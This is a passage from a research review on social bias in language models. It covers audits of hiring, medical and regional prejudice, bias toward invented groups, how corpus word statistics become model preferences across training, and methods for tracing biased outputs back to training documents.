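The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on six open models acting as recruiters. Advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered the scores of female candidates, and warmer wording partly reversed this. Wording with a coded message of exclusion lowered the scores of candidates who were not white, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1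 means complete separation. The main cause was an explicit label for the candidate's group, which real applications rarely contain in that form.

Evidence from actual applicants is scarcer. Ryan General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, reports on a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a platform that screens applicants with its own assessments. About 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had selected them at the rate of the most-selected group for each position. Because real applicants differ in many ways besides race, this figure can't isolate the effect of race as a matched pair does, but it shows how large a disparity can get when many employers use the same tool.

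### Medical advice

Doctors' treatment of pain gives good reason to look for bias in how models handle it. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. They also cite a large body of US research in which minority patients received less pain treatment than white patients. A model that learned medicine from text produced in such a system could copy the pattern.

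In the largest recent test, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salary and legal questions to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. A typical health prompt described two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor. They signalled the user's race in four ways: a first name in the chatbot's memory, an earlier conversation, an explicit label, or African American English (AAE).

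They then measured how much each signal changed the answers compared with the same prompts without a signal. The changes were almost identical for Black and white users signalled in the same way, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 when the same group was signalled in two different ways. Much of the change therefore comes from the presence of a name or label, regardless of which group it indicates. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average gap between Black and white users, while explicit labels and AAE often did. An auditor who used only names would have called these models fair and missed the gaps that labels often produced. The direction of the gap also varied by signal. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users under some signals and less favourable ones under others.

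Young and Matthews looked at pain treatment more closely. They tested 17 models on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, changing only the patient's race and sex. They compared each patient with a white man who had the same case and the same random seed, to reduce noise. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. For pain ratings this is strong evidence of equal treatment, since every difference was reliably smaller than one point out of ten. The evidence is weaker for opioids, where their first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Differences between models were much larger than any bias measured here. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings, so a hospital could substantially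 change its patients' treatment by switching models.

Small differences do appear in other tasks. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, three commercial models made 25,380 recommendations from dental X-rays, and all three changed some answers when the prompt included the patient's race or sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than white patients and Asian patients a slightly better one. The largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between two neighbouring answer categories. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that the Chinese model Qwen recommended less pain medication for women and transferred uninsured patients more often.

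Developers may also have worked hardest on biases involving race and sex. A triage audit that Young and Matthews cite checked models' decisions against what later happened to the patients. It found no harmful changes in priority because of race, language or insurance, but found them for patients with a psychiatric history, homeless patients and people who used drugs. Karvonen and Marks raise the same worry about hiring, that if realistic details can bring back the biases developers try hardest to remove, biases that get less attention are probably still there.

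### Conversation and regional prejudice

Ordinary chat answers often can't be counted as "yes" or "no", so someone has to judge whether two different answers amount to unequal treatment. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request from users with different names, and had both a language model and people rate the differences for harmful stereotypes. The two sometimes disagreed completely. When asked for the fastest man alive, ChatGPT named a comic-book hero to "Holly" and the sprinter Usain Bolt to "Khadijah". The language model rated this pair 0.88 for harmful stereotyping, while the human raters gave it −0.04. OpenAI picked this example because the disagreement was so large, so it doesn't show how often the language model's ratings are wrong. But when a study uses a language model to sort through a very large number of chats, its results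 depend on what that model classifies as a stereotype.

Later researchers have mostly avoided the problem by asking for short answers that a program can count, as Tonneau and colleagues did when they put names in a chatbot's memory. Researchers have also tried signals other than names. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of telling a model who the user is and found larger differences when the prompt explicitly stated the user's identity. Tamkin and colleagues had found the same for race when they compared labels with names. Few users state their race when they ask a question, so tests with explicit labels probably overstate the gaps most people would encounter.

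Models may be biased about places in ways that tests for racial or gender bias would miss. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a small test of this in February 2026. In *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, Kayser-Bril (2026) asked four open models which of two European cities had the more intelligent people, and put each pair to them twice. A city won or lost a point only if both answers agreed. Stockholm and Vienna ranked at or near the top for all four models, and Sofia, Marseille and Naples ranked at the bottom. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, although the developers had used different training data. The models' national origin made little difference, as the Polish model did not favour Warsaw and the two French models did not favour Paris.

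Kayser-Bril suggests that a model with these associations could mark down a job applicant from Naples, but the test did not include any applicants. The ranking also makes the associations look clearer than they are. When Kayser-Bril asked for the most stupid cities, only Google's Gemma 3 tended to reverse its order. Two models put Stockholm or Vienna first for almost any quality, and all four ranked cities on an adjective that Kayser-Bril had made up. Some of the ranking may reflect a general tendency to favour certain city names rather than an association with the people who live there. A matched-pair test with the applicant's home town as the only difference would show whether these patterns affect decisions.

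### Bias about groups that don't exist

All of these tests involve groups that people have written about for centuries. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and the University of Chicago used invented groups instead. They told models to act as hiring consultants in a fictional town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job opening and one applicant from each village. It picked one, learned whether the hire had worked out, and earned a point if it had. The jobs ranged from lawyer and doctor to receptionist and janitor. In the main version, every applicant had a 90% chance of success, whatever the village or job.

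The models nevertheless sorted the villages into different kinds of work. They did so more strongly than human participants in the same task, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models than in older and smaller ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. Suppose a model happens to pick a Tufa applicant for the first legal job and the hire goes well. Another Tufa applicant then looks like the safe choice for the next similar job. Each of the four kinds of job comes up only about ten times. At a 90% success rate, a model that stays with one village until somebody fails will make ten hires on average before it switches, so one early success can lead it to fill a whole profession from a single village.

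When all villages are equally good, this doesn't lower the model's success rate. Wu and colleagues also tested villages that differed, where each succeeded 90% of the time at one kind of job and less often, down to 75%, at the others. After 40 rounds, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which village was best at each kind of job. The models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and did no better after 80 rounds.

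A standard matched-pair test would miss this kind of bias because the favoured village depends on chance events early in a run, so the preferences can cancel out when a researcher averages over many runs. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports this pattern in a simulated workplace. When workers were identified only by numbers, stereotypes about who suited which job appeared within single runs but almost vanished in the average. When workers had names and descriptions, familiar stereotypes appeared in the averages. Biases from training should tend to recur across runs, unlike those a model forms from its own results, which should vary.

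The experiment with the villages made such bias easy to form. The model had no information about applicants except their village, and the prompt hinted that jobs need different skills. In a similar task about placing refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the sorting for most models. Asking models to be fair helped much less than offering them a bonus for variety, which shrank each time they hired from the same village for the same kind of job. With the bonus, almost all the models except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have. The bias also forms only when a system gets feedback on its earlier decisions, which a résumé screener that starts afresh with each applicant does not.

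Even so, the result shows that biased text cannot explain all the differences in how models treat groups. No corpus contains a stereotype about which jobs suit Tufa people, so the models cannot have copied one. Training could still contribute indirectly. People often judge a stranger by the last person they met from the same place, and a model could learn that habit from their writing. Post-training that rewards a model for scoring well on tasks might also teach it to stick with whatever has just worked. In either case, removing every prejudiced sentence about real groups from the corpus might not stop a model from forming new prejudices.

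## How does the way a corpus describes people become a preference in the model?

A language model learns how people describe one another the same way it learns which words go with "coffee". Pretraining only trains the model to predict text, and it predicts text about coffee better once it has learned that writers put "strong" before "coffee" far more often than "muscular". If writers also put "lazy" near the name of some group more often than near the names of other groups, learning that pairing improves prediction too.

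### Counting which words go together

A simple count of how often two words appear near each other is misleading, because common words appear near everything. Researchers therefore use pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares the actual number of joint appearances with the number that chance would produce:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here P(u) and P(v) are the shares of text windows that contain each word, and P(u, v) is the share that contains both. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point means they appear together twice as often.

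Suppose that, in a million windows of text, a group's name appears in 2,000 and "lazy" appears in 1,000. If the two words occurred independently, we would expect them to appear together in 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 windows. If they actually appear together in 8, four times the expected number, the PMI is log₂(4) = 2.

A model would learn the pairing because it slightly improves its predictions, and pretraining accumulates many such small gains. In the same counts, "lazy" appears in 0.1% of all windows but in 0.4% of those that contain the group's name. Suppose a model must estimate the chance that each window contains "lazy", and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is essentially how pretraining scores predictions. One model always puts the chance at 0.1%, while another raises it to 0.4% whenever the group's name appears. Of the 2,000 windows with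 the name, the second model's penalty is 2 bits lower in each of the 8 that contain "lazy" and about 0.004 bits higher in each of the other 1,992, for a total penalty roughly 7 bits lower.

A word with a high PMI can still be less likely to appear near a group's name than a more common word. Suppose "friendly" appears in 20,000 of the million windows, and in 40 of the windows that contain the group's name, as chance predicts. Its PMI with the group is zero, yet it appears near the group's name five times as often as "lazy" does. A model could learn the link with "lazy" perfectly and still give the sentence with "friendly" a higher probability. Studies that compare PMI with a model's preferences therefore have to account for how common each word is.

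PMI also doesn't account for what a sentence asserts. "It is a myth that they are lazy" counts as a joint appearance just as much as "They are lazy" does. A large model uses the whole passage to make its predictions, so it may treat these two sentences differently.

### The first evidence from word statistics

Psychologists measure associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly participants sort words. People are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than the reverse. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, looked for the same associations in GloVe, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it in web text, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

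Flower names were closer than insect names to a set of pleasant words, relative to a set of unpleasant ones, by 1.50 standard deviations on a measure that cannot exceed 2. Typically European American names were closer to the pleasant words than typically African American names were, with a difference of 1.41. Names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment gave a difference of 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with a shorter list.

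This is unusually direct evidence that the associations come from the text, because GloVe learned only from statistics about which words appear near each other, with no human raters, instructions or later training. But GloVe makes no decisions, so the result doesn't show that anyone would be treated worse. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also warn against comparing their effect sizes with those from human participants, since the two measure different things. They had to drop some of the African American names because they were too rare in the corpus.

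*Science* published the final version in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, without "necessarily" in the title. The argument behind that word is still important. The method that recovered prejudice about names also recovered accurate information, such as the proportion of women in different occupations. A program that learns from word statistics cannot separate the facts from the prejudices. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan argues that developers should decide explicitly which biases are acceptable instead of trying to "sanitize or eliminate" them.

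### Gender and jobs, from the corpus to the answers

Researchers can compare the text a language model writes with the text it was trained on. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this for 220 occupations, using OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Dolma, its pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each occupation, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents and counted words such as "she" and "father" in sentences that mentioned the job.

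Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women were also scarcer in Dolma than in the US workforce, so a model that copied the corpus perfectly would still misrepresent who does these jobs.

Thaler and colleagues then had the base model complete openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", 50 times for each combination of opening, occupation and sampling method. Occupations that leaned male in the corpus also leaned male in the completions, and this hardly depended on the wording. But women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the completions than in Dolma. The difference was largest in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and in installation and repair (14.1 points). Cleaning was the only sector where women's share rose.

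Some of this amplification may come from how Thaler and colleagues counted. They counted joint appearances within sentences for the corpus but whole responses for the model, and they discarded any response that contained both male and female words. Suppose that 70% of gendered words are male, and that each response contains two of them, chosen independently. Then 49% of responses have only male words and 9% have only female ones, so men make up about 84% of the responses that remain. The model would appear to have amplified the 70% lean even though it hadn't changed it. The effect is smaller in practice because real responses usually stick to one person, but it works in the direction they found.

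The overall lean reversed after post-training. Women's share was 10.5 percentage points higher than in the corpus in a version of OLMo trained on example answers, and 27.1 points higher in a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). These versions were also prompted differently, with instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a carpenter", so training may not explain the whole shift.

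The later training data favoured men in absolute terms. In the example answers, 61% of gendered words near occupations were male. The preference data also leaned male, but less in the accepted answers (an average imbalance of 12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). DPO trains a model on the difference between accepted and rejected answers, so it could push a model towards writing about women even though both sets mention men more often. Thaler and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind but did not retrain the model to test it.

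Post-training raised women's share almost everywhere, but by much less in some "men's jobs." In the final version, their share was about 51 percentage points above the corpus in architecture and engineering, but only 10 points above it in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

#### A newer model starts from the other side

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3 7B, a later model from the same institute. They asked the model for short life stories about people with a given job and let it choose each person's gender. Even the base model overrepresented women relative to US employment figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations.

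This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two studies used models with different pretraining data. The newer study also instructed the model to fill in missing details such as name and gender, while the older openings included no such instruction. Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories with employment figures and did not count gendered words in the pretraining corpus, so it is unclear whether OLMo 3 followed its corpus or departed from it.

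Across 15 occupations, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after DPO, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. If a job started at 50% women, a 3.14-fold increase in the odds would bring it to about 76%. There is good evidence that the odds at each stage are higher than in the base model, but much weaker evidence that each stage adds to the one before, because the uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap heavily.

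Word counts don't explain this increase. In the data for the first stage, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Perhaps the model learned to tell stories with a woman as the main character more often, a general habit that counts for individual jobs wouldn't show. Jobs still differed widely. Across all stages, the odds that a character was a woman were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, while the odds for carpenters were less than a hundredth of those for artists.

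Post-training also changed how the model wrote about people whose gender was stated in the prompt. After every stage, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, but after later stages they were not reliably more varied than the base model's. Only counting how many women appeared in the stories would not have revealed this difference.

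### When the preference appears

A finished model can't show when a preference formed, so Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 training checkpoints from several model families, including three sizes of OLMo 2. They used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs), and recorded how often each checkpoint gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than the other, after adjusting for length.

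They found bias rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which is 6.8% of the total. Their detailed scores show most of the rise came even sooner. The model's CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 58.4% at step 40,000, about 2% of the way through, and then by little more than one point over the rest of pretraining. The table gives the scores for several kinds of stereotype.

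| Stereotypes about | Before training | Step 10,000 | End of pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 52.3% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Social class and occupation | 47.4% | 67.9% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Gender | 56.9% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Race | 52.6% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 34.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| All pairs | 46.1% | 54.9% | 59.7% | 59.7% |

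The scores in the first column can't reflect learned stereotypes, because the model hasn't been trained yet. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, and the score then divides by the sentence's length in bytes. If "Muslim" and "Christian" are one token each, the sentence with the longer word gets the better score. Effects like this probably account for the 20.7% on religion. Some of the later rise may come from these effects fading as the model learns ordinary English, and a final score below 50% doesn't show that the model leans against religious stereotypes. The results for disability and social class are more convincing, since both started near 50% and passed 65% within 10,000 steps.

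#### The link with the corpus

Yahia and colleagues used PMI to find the correlation between corpus and model. They counted how often each descriptive word appeared within 40 words of a group's name, then subtracted the PMI for the opposite word from the PMI for the stereotyped one. If a group had a PMI of 2 with "lazy" and 0 with "diligent", the difference would be 2.

Once the correlation appeared, it strengthened quickly and persisted through post-training. It also held separately for most kinds of stereotype, so no single group or topic produced it. The counts for OLMo 2 came from a sample of the web text in its corpus, and those for Pythia 1B, an older open model, came from the text it processed in its first 10,000 training steps.

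Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes as part of learning language in general. As evidence, they report that bias scores rose together with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because many quantities rise quickly early in training and then level off, and any two curves with that shape will correlate strongly. The two scores also diverged later in training. After step 130,000, the LAMBADA score improved by almost 40%, while the CrowS-Pairs bias score rose by less than two points.

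#### Probabilities instead of decisions

Both collections measure associations, not decisions. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test about short passages. One question, for example, is which of two people failed classes at school, when the passage doesn't say. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. Later checkpoints of the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters, even after post-training. Since the stereotyped answer is about equally likely to be A, B or C, a model that keeps choosing A will seem almost unbiased. The researchers therefore could not use this test to follow how bias develops.

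The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters. Larger models may form associations at a different point in training, or may use context better when a writer mentions a stereotype to reject it.

### What post-training leaves inside the model

A model that scores 59.7% both before and after post-training could still have changed how it arrives at that score. To check this, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which swaps an internal state between runs to test whether it contributes to a result. They applied it to the base and post-trained versions of three small models: OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

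The method has three steps. First, the model processes both sentences normally, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and layer, along with how strongly it prefers the stereotyped sentence. Next, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the group's name, which should weaken any preference that depends on the group. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state from the normal run. The fraction of the lost preference that returns is

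effect = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

A value of 1 means that restoring this one state brought the whole preference back, and 0 means that it made no difference.

Before post-training, OLMo 2's normal preference for gender-stereotyped sentences was 0.241, measured as a difference in average log-probability. This means the model gave the stereotyped sentence about 27% more probability per token. Adding noise reduced the preference to 0.145. Restoring the state at the group's name in the first layer recovered 70% of that drop, bringing the preference back to about 0.21.

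The researchers then restored states in the base model using states from the post-trained version of the same model, and vice versa. These states worked almost exactly as well as each model's own. At the group's name in the first layer, the effects differed by at most 0.024. The pattern across layers was also similar before and after post-training. Post-training changed the strength of the preference somewhat, from a drop of 8.9% for profession stereotypes in Llama 3.2 to a rise of 14.1% for the same category in OLMo 2.

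So post-training seems to have left the associations in place, which is less surprising given how little it changed these models. The typical similarity between the two versions' weights was 0.987 for Llama 3.2, 0.995 for OLMo 2 and above 0.999 for Qwen2.5, where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction. The similar pattern in later layers is more informative than the close match in the first layer, where a model has only just begun to process a word. A match there mainly shows that both versions represent the group's name in a similar way.

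The results with noise also suggest a possible problem with the sentence pairs. The noise removed only 40% of the preference for gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 and 29% in Pythia. The rest may come from traces of the name that survived the noise, from other words that reveal the person's gender, or from something unrelated to gender. If a model finds "caring" more probable than "careless" in a sentence no matter who it is about, the test can still record a stereotype. For race in Qwen2.5, the noise removed about 85% of the preference, so that score depends much more clearly on the group.

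These findings are compatible with the large shifts that Thaler et al. and Gadhia et al. observed after post-training. A model can write about many more women when asked for a story and still assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair. The measures use different tasks, and post-training directly trains how a model responds to requests.

### Same text, different scores

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining to reduce bias effectively, but their comparisons show that choosing the intervention would be hard.

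Ten versions of Pythia 410M differed only in their random seed, which also changed the order of the text. Bias in these models rose early and then levelled off. Final overall scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet, so the same models looked roughly neutral on one test and biased on the other. The seed that came closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the one that came closest on StereoSet. Some of the scores for individual stereotypes are based on few examples. The 19-point spread on physical appearance, for instance, is a difference of 14 sentence pairs out of 72.

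The 25 data recipes varied more. Each produced a model with about a billion parameters from 100 billion tokens, and the overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. Beyond the mixed results of removing Reddit, several other changes had effects that would have been hard to predict:

- Keeping only the top 10% of pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another.
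- Mixing two corpora in a ratio of three to one gave a StereoSet score of 63.5%, higher than either corpus alone (61.9% and 61.0%).
- Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

Filtering for educational content had a larger effect. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of filtered web pages, scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs. Keeping only the 10% of pages that a classifier ranked highest for educational content lowered the score to 55.4%, and keeping only the top 3% lowered it to 52.0%. This seven-point drop is well beyond the four-point spread between seeds, although that spread was measured on a smaller model. On StereoSet, the same filtering lowered the score only from 61.9% to 60.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

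The educational filter may have removed pages that repeat stereotypes. It may also have removed so much everyday writing about people that the model learned less about the kinds of sentence in CrowS-Pairs. That would move its choices towards 50% without making it fairer. A developer who looked only at CrowS-Pairs would count either outcome as a success.

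## Can a biased answer be traced to particular training documents?

When Yahia and colleagues removed one source at a time from a corpus, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance rose whichever source they removed. A developer can learn very little from this about where those stereotypes came from. Data attribution tries to trace them to individual documents. Ideally, researchers would remove one document, retrain the model with everything else fixed, and measure how much the biased answer changes. Nobody can do this for each of the three billion documents behind a model like OLMo 2, so researchers estimate the result instead. They confirmed such estimates for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, by removing the documents and retraining, but the estimates are much less reliable for large language models.

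### Estimating the effect of a removal

The best-known estimate comes from influence functions, a tool that machine-learning researchers borrowed from statistics. If a developer removes example z, then

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and L(z) is the model's penalty on z. The gradient, ∇L(z), is the direction in which that penalty rises fastest. Training on z moved the parameters the opposite way, so removing z moves them back. H measures how sharply the average penalty over all the data rises when the parameters move. If changing a parameter would sharply raise the penalty on the other examples, H is large and removing z hardly moves that parameter.

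Suppose a model consists of a single number, the tone it predicts for sentences about some group. It is trained on five sentences with tone scores of −4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the penalty is half the squared distance between the number and the score, training sets the number to the mean, 0. The gradient for the hostile sentence is 0 − (−4) = 4. With H = 1 and n = 5, the formula predicts that removing this sentence would move the number to 0.8. Retraining on the other four moves it to 1. The estimate is too low because H still includes the deleted sentence. With a million sentences, this error would be negligible.

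The error does matter when a developer removes a large share of the data. For example, if 10,000 hostile sentences score −1 and 10,000 others score 0, the mean is −0.5. Removing one hostile sentence raises the mean by 0.000025. Removing all 10,000 raises it by 0.5, but the 10,000 separate estimates add up to only 0.25. Most stereotypes are probably closer to this case than to the first one, because many writers repeat them. Each document then has almost no influence, so a ranking of single documents can fail to identify a source even though the bias comes entirely from the text.

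To estimate how an answer would change, researchers combine the estimated shift in the parameters with the answer's sensitivity to each one. The hard part is working with H, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries.

### Removing articles from the New York Times

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues made the calculation practical for GloVe, the program whose word vectors Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found to contain human-like associations. They treated everything except the main word vectors as fixed, which splits H into one small block per word. This let them estimate the effect of removing each document in two corpora: 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007.

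Their main measure was how much closer science words are to male words than to female words, compared with arts words. It uses the same scale as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' effect sizes, where zero means no difference between science and arts words. The New York Times embeddings scored 1.14 and the Wikipedia embeddings 0.96.

Brunet and colleagues then removed the articles their method had selected, in sets of 10 to 10,000, and trained five new embeddings on each reduced corpus. The predicted and actual bias scores matched closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). Removing the chosen sets changed the measured bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets. Removing 1,000 New York Times articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association between men and science.

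They also used a simpler method to pick articles, based on how often words appear together. The table shows how the bias in the Wikipedia embeddings changed after each removal. A drop of more than 100% means the association reversed.

| Articles removed | Chosen by word counts | Chosen by influence estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

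Word counts probably do worse because they miss indirect links. Some of the most influential New York Times articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms.

Many of the articles' effects are easy to understand. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association, as did "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list of almost exclusively men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Other effects are harder to explain, such as that of a guide to Long Island events, which strengthened the association even though it announced an astronomy event hosted by a group for women in science.

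Astronomy comes up so often because of word rarity, which has little to do with prejudice. Removing documents moves the vectors of rare words most, and "astronomy" was the rarest science word in the test and "hers" the rarest female one. A small number of articles can therefore change the score a lot without much changing how the newspaper as a whole writes about women in science. As Brunet and colleagues point out, the reversal after removing 0.07% of the corpus is partly a weakness of the test. But the score's sensitivity to removing articles isn't unique to GloVe, since removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias also cut the score in word2vec, another embedding program, from 1.35 to 0.11.

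The experiment is good evidence about the effects of sets of articles, but it can't confirm the estimated effect of any single article. Brunet and colleagues estimated that even the most influential New York Times article, a report on hormone therapy, changed the bias by only about half a percent, or 0.006 on their scale. Bias scores for embeddings that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.124. They would have needed roughly 3,500 training runs with the article and 3,500 without it to distinguish its effect from chance.

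A later study of word embeddings, *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020), also acted on its estimates, using further training either to undo the effect of examples that amplified bias or to reinforce examples that reduced it. Both methods weakened the measured bias, and in some cases removed it.

### Influence estimates for large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a compact approximation of H, called EK-FAC, to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the most influential examples for larger models were related to the answer in more abstract ways. But influence fell to almost nothing when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. If a model completes "People from that town are" with "thieves", a page that mentions thieves first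 and the town second might get almost no credit for the answer, even if thousands of such pages exist.

A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They give three reasons:

- At this scale, any approximation of H introduces errors.
- The formula assumes that training has settled at the lowest penalty, as the mean does in the five-sentence example. Fine-tuning may stop before it gets there.
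- A change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

The third problem is the most serious for tracing bias, since better mathematics for H would not solve it.

Attribution methods can also respond to a document's style instead of its message. For *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe chat examples among 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and tested whether attribution methods could find the unsafe ones. A score of 1 means that a method ranked every unsafe example above all the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method called LESS, which compares gradients, scored 0.627. When the researchers added examples in which a model refuses a toxic request, the score fell to 0.372 because LESS flagged many of the refusals as unsafe. The score for a method that compares the model's internal states fell from 0.989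 to 0.585. The score for WildGuard, which classifies each example by its content and doesn't estimate influence, barely changed (0.827 to 0.817).

Although the task is called "toxicity/bias filtering", it tests for unsafe chat, not unequal treatment of groups. The same confusion would be a problem in tracing unequal treatment, because an essay that quotes an insult to condemn it looks much like a page written to insult. A developer who deleted both might remove some of the text from which the model learned to object to such insults.

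Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, checked whether the methods at least agree with one another. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each and compared 12 attribution methods, which relied on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. In one test, they used a simple predictor to guess, from one method's scores for two training documents, which document another method would rank as more influential. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that relied on the same kind of information. For methods that relied on different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used text embeddings.

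Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement, not accuracy, so their results don't show which method is right. But the results do mean that two auditors using respectable methods could blame different documents for the same biased answer. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want.

### Searching the corpus for the model's words

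Another approach searches the training data for the model's own words instead of relying on estimates. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those with the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how relevant they look to the whole conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer because the developers sorted the corpus in advance, which lets the tool look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

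A match proves that the model's training data contained the phrase. If an assistant insults people from Naples in the exact words of an old forum post, the model could have copied the insult from that post, but it might have written the same sentence without it. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

Failing to find a match is even weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a stereotype in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) gives an example from programming. When the researchers renamed the variables in a piece of code, each new name broke up the matching text, and OLMoTrace did worse than a competing method at finding the original in passages longer than 15 tokens. Paraphrased prejudice should be at least as hard to find. Many of the biased outputs that matter most, such as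 a "no" to a loan application or a suggested salary of $58,000, also contain too little text to have anything distinctive to search for.

### Tracing bias in feedback

Bias should be easier to trace in preference data, because there are far fewer comparisons than web pages and each one records an explicit choice. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect raters' biases in the data used to train reward models. The influence estimates can also help non-expert raters judge more like experts.

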